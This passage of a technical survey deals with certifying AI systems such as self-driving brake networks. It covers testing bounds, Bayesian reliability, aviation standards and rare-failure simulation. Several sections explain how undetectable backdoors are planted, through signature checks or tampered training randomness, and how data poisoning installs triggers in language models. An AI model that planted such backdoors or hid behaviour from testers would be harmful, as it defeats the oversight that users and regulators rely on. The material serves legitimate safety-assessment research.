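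The lower bound on the error can be twice as high. The distances from any estimate to 0 and to 0.1 add up to at least 0.1, so when the results are uninformative, the error averaged over the two models is at least 0.05. Multiplying by 0.905 gives 0.045. Srivastava's proof loses the factor of two because it uses only whether the estimate is on the correct side of 0.05.

Almost all of this error comes from $\delta$. If triggers were as rare in use as in tests, the bound would be about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. So the theorem shows how large an error a mismatch between testing and use could cause, but not that any real system has such triggers. One of Srivastava's examples is a car tested mostly on clear roads and then sold to somebody who drives in snow every day. The obvious remedy there is to test the car in snow.

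Srivastava's next theorem therefore lets the evaluator choose every test freely, in the light of all earlier results. The triggers are now scattered at random by a hash function, which assigns each input a random-looking number. Any input the evaluator picks is a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, so $m$ tests find one with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. The average error is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon).$$

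| Tests | Chance of meeting no trigger in random tests | Minimum error, random tests | Minimum error, chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.025 | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.023 | $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.009 | none |
| 3 million | 5% | 0.001 | none |

The bound for chosen tests is tiny because it cannot exceed $\varepsilon/4$. An evaluator who ran no tests and reported a loss of zero would be wrong by only about one in a million on average. Srivastava acknowledges that triggers scattered evenly over all inputs are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The theorem therefore doesn't show that freely chosen tests can miss a common danger. It matters only when the target is itself tiny, and then, as with the two cars, ruling out a failure probability of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ tests.

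A danger can be rare for every tester and common in use only if the inputs in use depend on where the triggers are. Srivastava's third construction does this with a *trapdoor function* $f$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, a request $x$ and a code $c$, and the model misbehaves when $f(c) = x$. If both parts are 128 bits long, a random input is a trigger with probability $2^{-128}$. A billion random tests a second for a century would have a probability of about $10^{-20}$ of finding one. Someone with the key can compute the right code for any request, so every input they send can be a trigger.

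This construction has a weakness, which Srivastava also points out. An evaluator who can compute $f$ can pick any code $c$, calculate $x = f(c)$, and submit the pair, so the result holds only if the evaluator can't compute $f$. Someone who managed to read $f$ off the model's weights could make triggers at will. The result also requires an adversary who holds the key and supplies the inputs.

Srivastava argues that looking inside the model solves the problem, given a probe that reads the model's internal state and detects triggers better than chance. But the theorem also lets the white-box evaluator sample inputs from real use, which the black-box evaluator may not do, and that access alone would be enough to solve the problem. To estimate the average loss to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the white-box evaluator would need about 990,000 samples from real use and as many from testing by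 Srivastava's formula, even with a perfect probe. A black-box evaluator who ran the model on inputs from real use and averaged the losses would need about 18,400.

The proof also has a gap because it treats every test sample as evidence about the loss on triggers, although a million samples contain about one trigger when $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$. Access to the system's internals may still be very valuable, but this theorem doesn't show how valuable, because it changes two things at once.

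### Backdoors that nobody can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor in the model, then sell customers a small change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval.

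"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that can be added to any model using *digital signatures*, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can query both the original and the altered model can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. Seeing some doctored inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones. Someone who reads the code might notice the signature check.

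In Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction, the attacker runs the standard training algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient method can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data, unless certain mathematical problems are much easier than cryptographers believe. They prove this for a method called random Fourier features and for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. Both are far simpler than the networks that drive cars or write text, and the paper leaves open whether an attacker could do the same with other popular training methods.

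Ordinary inputs almost never trigger these backdoors. Testing could therefore correctly certify that the bank's model has a very low failure probability on the usual mix of applications, but the certificate wouldn't protect the bank from a customer who had bought the method for triggering the backdoor.

Undetectable backdoors also limit what can be proved about a classifier. Suppose an honest training method produces classifiers that are *robust*, meaning that no small change to an input alters the answer. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor through that method, there are also classifiers that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the honest ones, yet a small change to any input can alter their answers. A fast verifier that could prove the honest classifiers robust would distinguish the two kinds, so no such verifier can exist. It also follows that if a fast verifier does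 prove the honest classifiers robust, nobody can hide such a backdoor among them. This is a good reason to prefer training methods whose results are easy to verify.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making backdoors harmless instead of looking for them. A client could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the trainer followed the agreed algorithm, but this requires much more computation from the trainer and doesn't help if the client also relies on the trainer to design the algorithm. Retraining the model a little may not work, since an attacker can make signature backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt an attacker's changes if the client knows roughly how large they are, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan around it.

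### Safe programs that no rulebook can clear

Some questions cannot be answered even with full access to the code and unlimited time. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a checker that decides whether each may run. The programs must never perform a certain forbidden action. A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules under which every approval comes with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

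The evidence of a violation is the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden action, and anyone can check it by running the program for that long. In general, safety has no such evidence. For example, a program might test the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still unproven when Pérez-Acle wrote. More generally, a program can run some other computation and perform the forbidden action only if that computation stops. A rulebook that could approve every safe program could therefore identify every computation that never stops. Turing's work on the halting problem shows that this is impossible.

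A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program always fails to approve some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a safe program. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that the rulebook would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program, so there is none, and the program searches forever without doing any harm. It is only a fixed amount longer than the code that checks the evidence. Adding a rule to approve it produces a new rulebook, which fails to approve another safe program of the same kind.

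If there is a time limit, a checker can answer the question by running the program until time is up. But no checker that is always right can be much faster. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong whenever it finishes early enough for the program to act on the prediction. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of eight checkers, and only the checker that used the whole time limit was right about the program written against it.

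Useful checkers remain possible because they don't need to approve every safe program. A checker has to approve the programs people need and reject all unsafe ones, which it can do if the needed programs have a form that is easy to check. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, rejects whatever it can't prove safe, including some harmless programs. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal works the same way. If an AI has to supply a proof with its program, the theorem's only effect is that safe programs are rejected when the AI can't find a proof for them.

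The theorem also requires programs with no fixed limit on time or memory. A single pass through a neural network always finishes after a known number of steps, so the obstacle to verifying the braking network is the amount of computation, as with the NP-complete problems that verifiers face. The theorem applies more directly to AI agents that write and run code.

### Do trained networks fail like this?

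One objection is that these cases are all extreme, since ordinary training doesn't scatter failures with a hash function or build a signature check into a braking system. Srivastava writes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical" after running 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. For every program length, the typical unsafe program performed the forbidden action within six steps, and a test of 128 steps caught all the unsafe programs.

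Theory also gives a reason to expect that some kinds of hidden trigger can be found. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who plant a backdoor only by adding falsely labelled examples to the training data. If a network can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can rerun the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defence either both succeeded or both stayed at chance.

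This is reassuring about one route of attack, but it doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues do. The defender also needs full access to the model and many inputs already known to be triggers. A tester who has only random inputs would first have to find those triggers, which is the original problem, and each one takes about $1/\varepsilon$ tests.

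The argument about the two cars needs neither cryptography nor an attacker. Its set $S$ contained people in dark coats and a white van, the sort of thing a vision network might get wrong. Anyone who thinks real networks don't fail this way believes that their failures are either common enough to find or predictable from their behaviour on nearby inputs. That may well be true of most networks, but passing a series of tests can't confirm it for a particular car, because car B would probably have passed the same tests.

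Typical behaviour is also a poor guide when someone is looking for exceptions, or when the system can react to being tested. "When operation differs from the tests" examines the second possibility. Pérez-Acle's programs were random strings of instructions, whereas an AI agent writes programs for a purpose.

Engineers can still argue from experience with similar networks. If a hundred earlier braking systems had no hidden failures, the next one probably has none either. But engineers can know that the earlier systems had none only if someone watched them long enough to find failures as rare as the ones in question.

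## Adding prior evidence to test results

The $3/n$ bound gives no credit for experience with earlier systems, but Bayesian statistics does. Before the tests, an assessor writes down how probable each possible failure rate is. This distribution is the *prior*. After the tests, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the chance of getting the observed results at that rate, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*. A system with failure rate $\lambda$ per hour survives $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so after $t$ hours without a failure,

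$$p(\lambda \mid \text{no failure in } t \text{ hours}) \;\propto\; p(\lambda)\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Unlike a confidence level, the posterior is a probability about this particular car, but somebody has to supply the prior and defend it.

### What a clean record is worth on its own

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, start with an observer who knows nothing about the system beforehand. They represent this by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability that the system runs for another $s$ hours without one is then

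$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a one in a million chance of running another billion. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must first see it run for a billion hours without failure.

This prior is an odd way to represent ignorance, because it gives ten times as much weight to rates between 0.1 and 1 per hour as to rates between 0.01 and 0.1. Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic". Giving equal weight to every power of ten, the obvious alternative, doesn't work either. Nothing limits how small the rate could be, so after a test with no failures the posterior probabilities add up to infinity.

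They also consider an observer who already has beliefs about the system's reliability. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts only a thousand hours. They work out which priors, from a standard family, would let the observer conclude after the test that the system meets the requirement. Any such observer must have been almost convinced before the test. In one example, the observer must already give the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raises this to 50%. In another, the starting figure is 49.9%.

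### Stating only part of a prior

Few assessors could justify a probability for every possible failure rate. An assessor might defend being 90% sure that the rate is below a target, but have no view on how that 90% is spread across the rates below it. Many complete priors fit such a statement, and some give much more favourable answers than others. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*, which uses the least favourable of these priors.

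Suppose a car must have at most $b$ fatal crashes per mile. The developers aimed for a lower rate, $\varepsilon$, and the assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that they achieved it. For a clean record, it is easy to see what the least favourable prior looks like. The probability $\theta$ sits exactly at $\varepsilon$, because a safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record. The rest sits just above $b$, where the car misses its requirement by so little that tests have the most trouble exposing it. After $n$ miles without a fatal crash,

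$$\mathbb{P}[\text{rate} \le b] \;\ge\; \frac{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-bn}}.$$

The arithmetic is simpler with odds. The odds that the car meets its requirement start at $\theta/(1-\theta)$, and $n$ clean miles multiply them by $e^{(b-\varepsilon)n}$. Reaching 95% means reaching odds of 19 to 1, so

$$n = \frac{1}{b-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}\right).$$

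With a target ten times stricter than the requirement, $\varepsilon = b/10$, this gives:

| Prior confidence $\theta$ | Clean miles needed for 95% posterior confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5.7/b$ |
| 50% | $3.3/b$ |
| 90% | $0.83/b$ |
| 95% | none |

Simple counting takes $3/b$ miles, though its 95% doesn't mean the same thing as the Bayesian 95%. The Bayesian method takes fewer miles only if the assessor's prior confidence is above about 56%.

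The saving comes entirely from the prior. An assessor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the tests need only roughly double the odds to reach 95%. For an assessor who starts at 50%, the tests must multiply the odds by 19. If the first assessor should have started at 50%, the posterior after $0.83/b$ miles is 68% instead of 95%, and the assessor could not detect the mistake from the clean record.

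No amount of clean driving can justify a claim stricter than $\varepsilon$ either. The assessor has not specified how belief is spread at or below $\varepsilon$, so all of it may sit at $\varepsilon$.

### Deaths and runs of failures

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the human death rate that RAND used, and assumes that the developers aimed for a rate a hundred times lower. A fleet needs 69 million miles without a death if prior confidence in that target is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%, compared with RAND's 275 million.

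By Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while simple counting would require 435 million. They calculate that after 43 deaths, the fleet would need 79 billion miles to support a claim that its death rate is 20% lower than the human rate. With a uniform prior, which gives nearly the same answers as counting, it would need 6.4 billion.

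The assessor's optimism causes this. If the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is below $\varepsilon$, it could still be far below, and Zhao and colleagues allow rates as low as $10^{-15}$ per mile, a floor set by events like a tyre bursting on a highway. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at that floor, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the rate being below $\varepsilon$. If the floor were $10^{-12}$, one death would raise the requirement to about 920 million miles. The higher floor seems more realistic for a count like Waymo's, which includes crashes that other people cause.

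The least favourable prior also depends on which quantity is being calculated. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the least favourable prior for one quantity, such as confidence in a bound, to calculate another, such as the average failure rate, can give an answer that is too optimistic.

These calculations all treat miles or tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the result of each test depend on the result before it. They find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing, because a long enough run of tests without failures lowers confidence. In some cases, a record with no failures supports less confidence than a record with a few.

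An example makes this plausible. Suppose a car fails in 1% of emergency stops, and its failures come in spells of about 1,000 stops, perhaps because its camera slips out of line and stays that way until the next service. A spell starts only about once in 100,000 stops. If the stops were independent, the chance of 300 in a row without a failure would be 5%. With spells, the chance is about 99%, so the clean record is almost no evidence about the failure rate. A few isolated failures would at least be evidence that failures don't come in long spells.

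Salako and Zhao also find cases where assuming independence does no harm. Testers can make independence more believable by spreading the stops over many cars, days and places.

### What could justify the prior for a neural network?

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from history and asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be as good as their developers hoped. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If a development method has succeeded on all of $n$ earlier products, and the assessor had no prior view of it, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is

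$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

Eight successes out of eight give 90%, but only if someone knows that all eight earlier products succeeded. Showing by counting that one product has a failure rate of at most $b/10$ takes about $30/b$ failure-free miles, or $240/b$ for all eight. Testing the new car directly takes only $3/b$. The historical argument saves effort only if the earlier products have already driven those miles in ordinary use.

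The new product must also resemble the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs. They ask how similar, if at all, building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is to building one that passes on the pilot's commands electronically. Similarity is also hard to measure between two braking networks with the same structure but different training data.

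The closest available evidence comes from an earlier version of the same car. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the 95% claim above. Zhao and colleagues find that the new version needs no miles of its own if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, 19 million if the assessor is 99% certain, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% certain. Driving the old version further can eventually weaken the case for the new version. An extremely long record without a death is most likely if the old version is almost perfect, and under the least favourable prior, the new version misses its target in that case.

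A new version of a system may be worse than the one it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs reach a stage where a fix is as likely to do harm as good. In ordinary software, engineers can at least keep a change small and separate it from the rest of the program, whereas retraining a neural network may alter every weight.

Proofs may be the best source of prior confidence, especially for simple parts of the system. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a separate safety subsystem that contains no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can use conventional methods to verify a rule like "brake fully if the radar detects an object within stopping distance", but they still have to show that the radar will detect a child at that distance.

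Proofs about the network itself are harder to convert into a number. If a verifier proves that a network gives the right distance for every image a generator can produce, $\theta$ should presumably go up, but it is unclear by how much. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about machine learning, list doubts that an assessor should consider, including missed hazards, personal bias and too little test coverage. They call the method for turning such doubts into a level of confidence "very much a research topic". Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still find gaps compared with conventional systems, and say only that the extensions they identify may reduce them somewhat.

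A prior of 90% for a neural policy is therefore mostly a judgment. The judgment may be good, but an assessor who uses it to halve the required mileage is relying on opinion instead of testing for the other half.

### How aviation certifies ordinary software

Aviation regulators avoid choosing $\theta$ by not requiring a failure probability for software. A worn bearing fails at an unpredictable time, but engineers can estimate the failure rate from data on thousands of others. A software fault is present in every copy from the first day and causes trouble whenever an input triggers it. This is why the FAA's limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour doesn't cover software faults.

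Developers instead follow the DO-178C standard. They write down what the software must do, trace the code to those requirements, review each step and derive tests from the requirements. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. The work required depends on how bad a failure would be. If a failure could be catastrophic, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

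The committee behind DO-178C's predecessors considered numerical requirements. Littlewood and Strigini quote its conclusion that the available methods for estimating the probability of remaining errors were not trustworthy enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage in which DO-178C gives the same reason for offering no guidance on such methods.

Littlewood and Strigini object that this is inconsistent. If a risk analysis shows that an aircraft needs a system with a failure rate of $10^{-9}$, the passengers need that rate whether failures come from mechanical faults or software bugs. They consider lists of good practice far too weak to demonstrate such a rate. Airliners have nonetheless been remarkably safe, so the process must contribute something to safety.

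Rushby, in *Indefeasible Assurance*, gives an explanation that he credits to Strigini and Povyakalo. The development activities give assessors high confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all, and flight experience does the rest. Suppose the assessors are 90% sure of this, and the aircraft have flown $r$ hours without a catastrophe. If faulty software would survive $r$ hours with probability $u$, the chance of surviving another $r$ hours is

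$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1\,u^2}{0.9 + 0.1\,u},$$

which is at least 97.4% whatever $u$ is. Without the prior, the figure was 50%. Even for another $10r$ hours, the chance is at least 92.7%.

A new aircraft model enters service with only a few planes, so it flies few hours in its first six months, and the test flights may be enough evidence that it will be safe for those hours. Those months of flying then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. If a problem appears, the regulator can ground the fleet while engineers fix it.

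This works because a fairly small program might have no dangerous faults. But a vision network is bound to misread some images, so its assessors can't assign a 90% probability to a failure rate of zero.

We also learn much less about a network from the DO-178C activities. The code that runs one is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, so a few test images can exercise every line of it, however bad the weights are. No one can trace an individual weight to the requirement "detect pedestrians in dark coats".

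### Machine learning in aircraft

As of late 2026, regulators are still working out what to ask for instead. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a new draft of its guidance in June 2026. Under the approach EASA (2026) described to a conference of aviation authorities that September, a developer declares the conditions in which the system will operate and shows that the training data represent them. The developer must also show that the network works on new data and tolerates disturbances, and connect these results to the aircraft's safety assessment. After the system enters service, the operator monitors it for declining performance and changes in the data it receives.

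EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and holds that AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation. But its description does not explain how to turn good data management into a failure probability. Tests on representative data still give a bound of about $3/n$, and careful data collection mainly gives more reason to believe the data are representative.

The proposed specifications cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. Unmanned Airspace reports that the specifications apply to networks trained on examples, and that EASA will address generative AI and *reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns by trial and error, later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

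In the United States, the FAA's limits on failure conditions apply to an aircraft system whether or not it contains a neural network. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly developing an industry standard meant to show how developers can certify a system that does contain one. The standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, and like DO-178C, it covers the development process. The committee began work in 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the target for publication. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out in June 2026, still lists the standard as under development.

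The standard is also less developed for reinforcement learning. EUROCAE planned a report for June 2027 on what it lacks for such systems. The gap matters particularly for neural controllers, because engineers often train them by trial and error in a simulator.

### When the safety claim is wrong

Even a careful safety argument can be wrong. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent example and argues that risk assessments should include the chance of such a mistake. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) illustrates the effect on risk with invented numbers. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in every hundred. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces an accident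 risk of about one in a thousand.

In general, suppose the assessor believes with probability $P$ that the failure probability per flight is at most $q_L$, and is sure that it is at most $q_H$ even if that claim is false. The chance of an accident on the next flight is then at most

$$P\,q_L + (1-P)\,q_H.$$

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of an assessor who is 99% sure of a claim of $10^{-9}$, with $q_H = 10^{-3}$. The result is about $10^{-5}$, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so proving $10^{-12}$ instead of $10^{-9}$ would make no noticeable difference.

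Safe operation gradually reduces the doubt. After $n$ flights without an accident, a high failure probability is no longer believable, and the worst remaining case is a failure probability of about $1/n$. The part of the risk that comes from doubt is then at most about

$$\frac{1-P}{P}\cdot\frac{0.37}{n}.$$

With 80% confidence in a claim of $10^{-5}$, about 1,000 safe flights bring the total risk down to $10^{-4}$, which matches the figure Bishop and colleagues give. With 99% confidence in a claim of $10^{-9}$, it takes about 3.7 million safe flights before doubt about the claim adds no more to the total risk than the claimed risk itself. No one can rely on the number in the certificate until the aircraft have flown that many, which a large fleet can do in a few years.

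Bishop and colleagues recommend adding a fallback claim, a weaker bound that probably holds even if the main argument fails. In the $10^{-9}$ example, suppose the assessor is 95% sure that, if the main claim is false, the failure probability is still at most $10^{-4}$. The risk on the first flight then falls from $10^{-5}$ to about $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$.

A bound of $10^{-4}$ is also modest enough to test, since it takes about 30,000 failure-free trials at 95% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini report that under British nuclear industry guidelines, engineers can never assume a lower failure probability than this for safety-critical software. If they need a lower one, they have to add a separate safety mechanism.

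## Estimating rare failures with fewer simulations

A simulator lets engineers run far more tests than they could on a road, but rare failures use up even a large budget. If engineers draw $N$ simulated runs from the test distribution and each fails with probability $p$, the share of runs that fail estimates $p$ with a relative error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

For $p = 10^{-5}$, getting the error down to 10% takes about 10 million runs, of which about 100 fail. At a minute per run, that is 19 years of computing. Certifying that $p$ is at most $10^{-5}$ takes only 300,000 runs, but all of them must succeed.

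No method can do much better if the failures could be anywhere, as "What no test of a black box can establish" explains. Faster methods work only if a search can find the failures. Engineers can then simulate the dangerous situations more often than they would normally occur, and correct the estimate for this afterwards.

### Finding failures and measuring how often they happen

*Falsification* means searching for any disturbance that makes the system fail. The search usually relies on a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. A program might start with a pedestrian who steps out 60 metres ahead on a dry road, then shorten the distance, add rain and darken the pedestrian's coat, keeping the changes that bring the car closer to a collision. Corso and colleagues describe programs that do this with general-purpose optimisation,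 path planning and reinforcement learning.

Engineers can replay a crash found this way and fix the fault. But the number of runs it took to find the crash doesn't show how likely it is, because the program was searching for crashes. A crash found on the fiftieth run might happen once in a thousand emergency stops or once in a trillion. A search that finds no crashes is also weak evidence of safety, since it may not have tried the conditions that cause them.

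Corso and colleagues treat falsification, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability as three separate tasks. A search for the most likely failure ranks a failure in ordinary rain above one in a freak storm. The probability of the most likely failure is not the total failure probability, because many less likely failures can have a higher combined probability.

In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) call it trivial to show that failures exist in unstructured settings such as city traffic. No car can stop for somebody who jumps out a metre in front of it, so it is more useful to estimate how often a car will crash than to show that it can.

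### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws runs from a proposal distribution that makes failures more frequent, then gives each run a weight to undo the change. Write $g(x)$ for the probability density of a disturbance $x$ under the test distribution, $q(x)$ for its density under the proposal, and $F$ for the set of disturbances that cause a failure. The estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \in F], \qquad w(x) = \frac{g(x)}{q(x)}.$$

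If the proposal makes a certain gust a thousand times more common, each failure in that gust counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every disturbance that causes a failure. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\int_F \frac{g(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx - p^2\right).$$

The integral becomes large if the proposal rarely produces some failures that are fairly common under the test distribution.

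The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they normally occur. Every weight would then equal $p$, so the variance would be zero and a single run would give the exact answer. But building this proposal requires already knowing $F$ and $p$.

An approximation can still greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and a car leaves its lane whenever a gust from the right exceeds 4.26 standard deviations, which has a probability of about $10^{-5}$. If the testers instead draw gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.26, half the runs fail, and a run just past the limit counts as about a nine-thousandth of a failure. The formula gives a 10% error after about 480 runs, compared with 10 million when gusts are drawn from the original distribution.

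That calculation relied on knowing where the failures were. When testers don't know this, they can learn a proposal from earlier runs. In the *cross-entropy method*, they choose a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable centre. They run a batch, fit the family to the most dangerous 1% to 20% of runs, draw a new batch from the fitted distribution, and repeat until the batches contain many failures. Corso and colleagues also describe a method that learns from earlier, less safe versions of the same controller, which fail more often but in related ways.

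The weights are also correct only if the test distribution is accurate for very strong gusts, where testers have little data. "When operation differs from the tests" covers such errors, and "Estimating rare failures of language models" applies importance sampling to text.

### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation*, or *multilevel splitting*, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. Let $c$ be the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian during a run, so a collision means $c = 0$. For decreasing distances $\epsilon_1 > \epsilon_2 > \dots > \epsilon_K = 0$,

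$$p = \mathbb{P}[c \le \epsilon_1]\;\prod_{k=2}^{K}\mathbb{P}[c \le \epsilon_k \mid c \le \epsilon_{k-1}].$$

The algorithm can choose the distances as it goes:

1. Simulate 1,000 ordinary runs and sort them by $c$.
2. Keep the 100 closest calls. The largest $c$ among them becomes the next threshold, which a run passes with a probability of about 0.1.
3. Copy these 100 runs until there are 1,000 again.
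4. Change each copy slightly at random and simulate it. Accept changes in a way that respects the test distribution, and reject any that put the run back above the threshold.
5. Repeat from the sorting step until at least a tenth of the runs are collisions, then multiply the probabilities together.

Subset simulation can estimate a probability of $10^{-5}$ with five levels of 1,000 runs, where each level has probability 0.1. In the ideal case, where the runs at each level are independent, one level has a squared relative error of $0.9/(0.1 \times 1000) = 0.009$. The five add up to 0.045, a relative error of about 21%. This takes 5,000 runs in total, while plain simulation needs about 2.2 million for the same error. For a probability of $10^{-9}$, nine levels of 1,800 runs give the same error with 16,200 runs, compared with about 22 billion plain runs.

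Real results are worse than this because copies of the same run resemble each other, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent runs. Changing each copy several times makes them less alike, but every change needs another simulation.

Subset simulation also relies on near misses to guide the search towards failures. If a car fails without warning around white vans, keeping the runs with the shortest stopping margins won't move the search towards white vans.

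### When the proposal misses a region

Suppose the car can leave its lane on either side. Region A contains gusts from the right above 4.75 standard deviations and has probability $10^{-6}$. Region B contains gusts from the left above 4.29 standard deviations and has probability $9 \times 10^{-6}$. The true failure probability is $10^{-5}$.

The testers happen to discover A first and centre their proposal on it. After 1,000 runs, their estimate will almost certainly be close to $10^{-6}$, with a relative error of about 7% according to the usual formula. The true value is ten times higher, more than a hundred error bars away.

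In theory, the estimate is still correct on average, because a normal distribution gives every gust some probability. But that average depends on runs that land in B, each of which would have a weight of over 50 trillion. The chance that a run lands in B is less than one in $10^{19}$, so in practice nobody will ever see one.

The usual warning signs don't help here. Corso and colleagues suggest looking for large weights, which indicate a poor proposal, but all the weights the testers observe come from A and are small. Repeating the exercise gives the same answer, which the testers could mistake for confirmation.

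In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), Arief, Huang and colleagues analyse a two-sided problem of this kind, with a normal disturbance and a proposal centred on one side. They prove that as failures become rarer, the number of runs must grow exponentially with the distance to the failure region. With far fewer runs, the estimate settles near the probability of failure on the side the proposal covers, and the reported error is misleadingly small.

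They also tested several methods on a failure region with two separate places where failures were most likely. The failure probabilities were tiny, such as $4 \times 10^{-24}$. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its reported error was mostly below 5%. Subset simulation gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method worked well with a mixture of two normal distributions, but testers of a real black box wouldn't know that two was the right number.

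### Keeping some ordinary runs

A *defensive mixture* limits the damage from a bad proposal by drawing some runs from the test distribution itself. If $s(x)$ is the proposal aimed at known failures and $\alpha$ is the share of runs it gets,

$$q(x) = \alpha\,s(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(x), \qquad w(x) \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

The weights are bounded because $q(x)$ is never less than $(1-\alpha)\,g(x)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, no run counts as more than two failures.

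But only the ordinary runs have a realistic chance of reaching B. If half of 10,000 runs are ordinary, there is a 4.4% chance that at least one of them reaches it. If none does, the estimate stays at about $10^{-6}$. If one does, it counts as almost two failures, and the estimate jumps to about $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 20 times too high. For a 95% chance of seeing B at least once, the testers need about 670,000 runs, twice as many as with plain simulation. The number of runs the mixture needs to find an unseen region therefore still follows the $1/p$ rule.

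The limit on the weights does make a valid confidence bound possible. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove that with confidence $1-\beta$,

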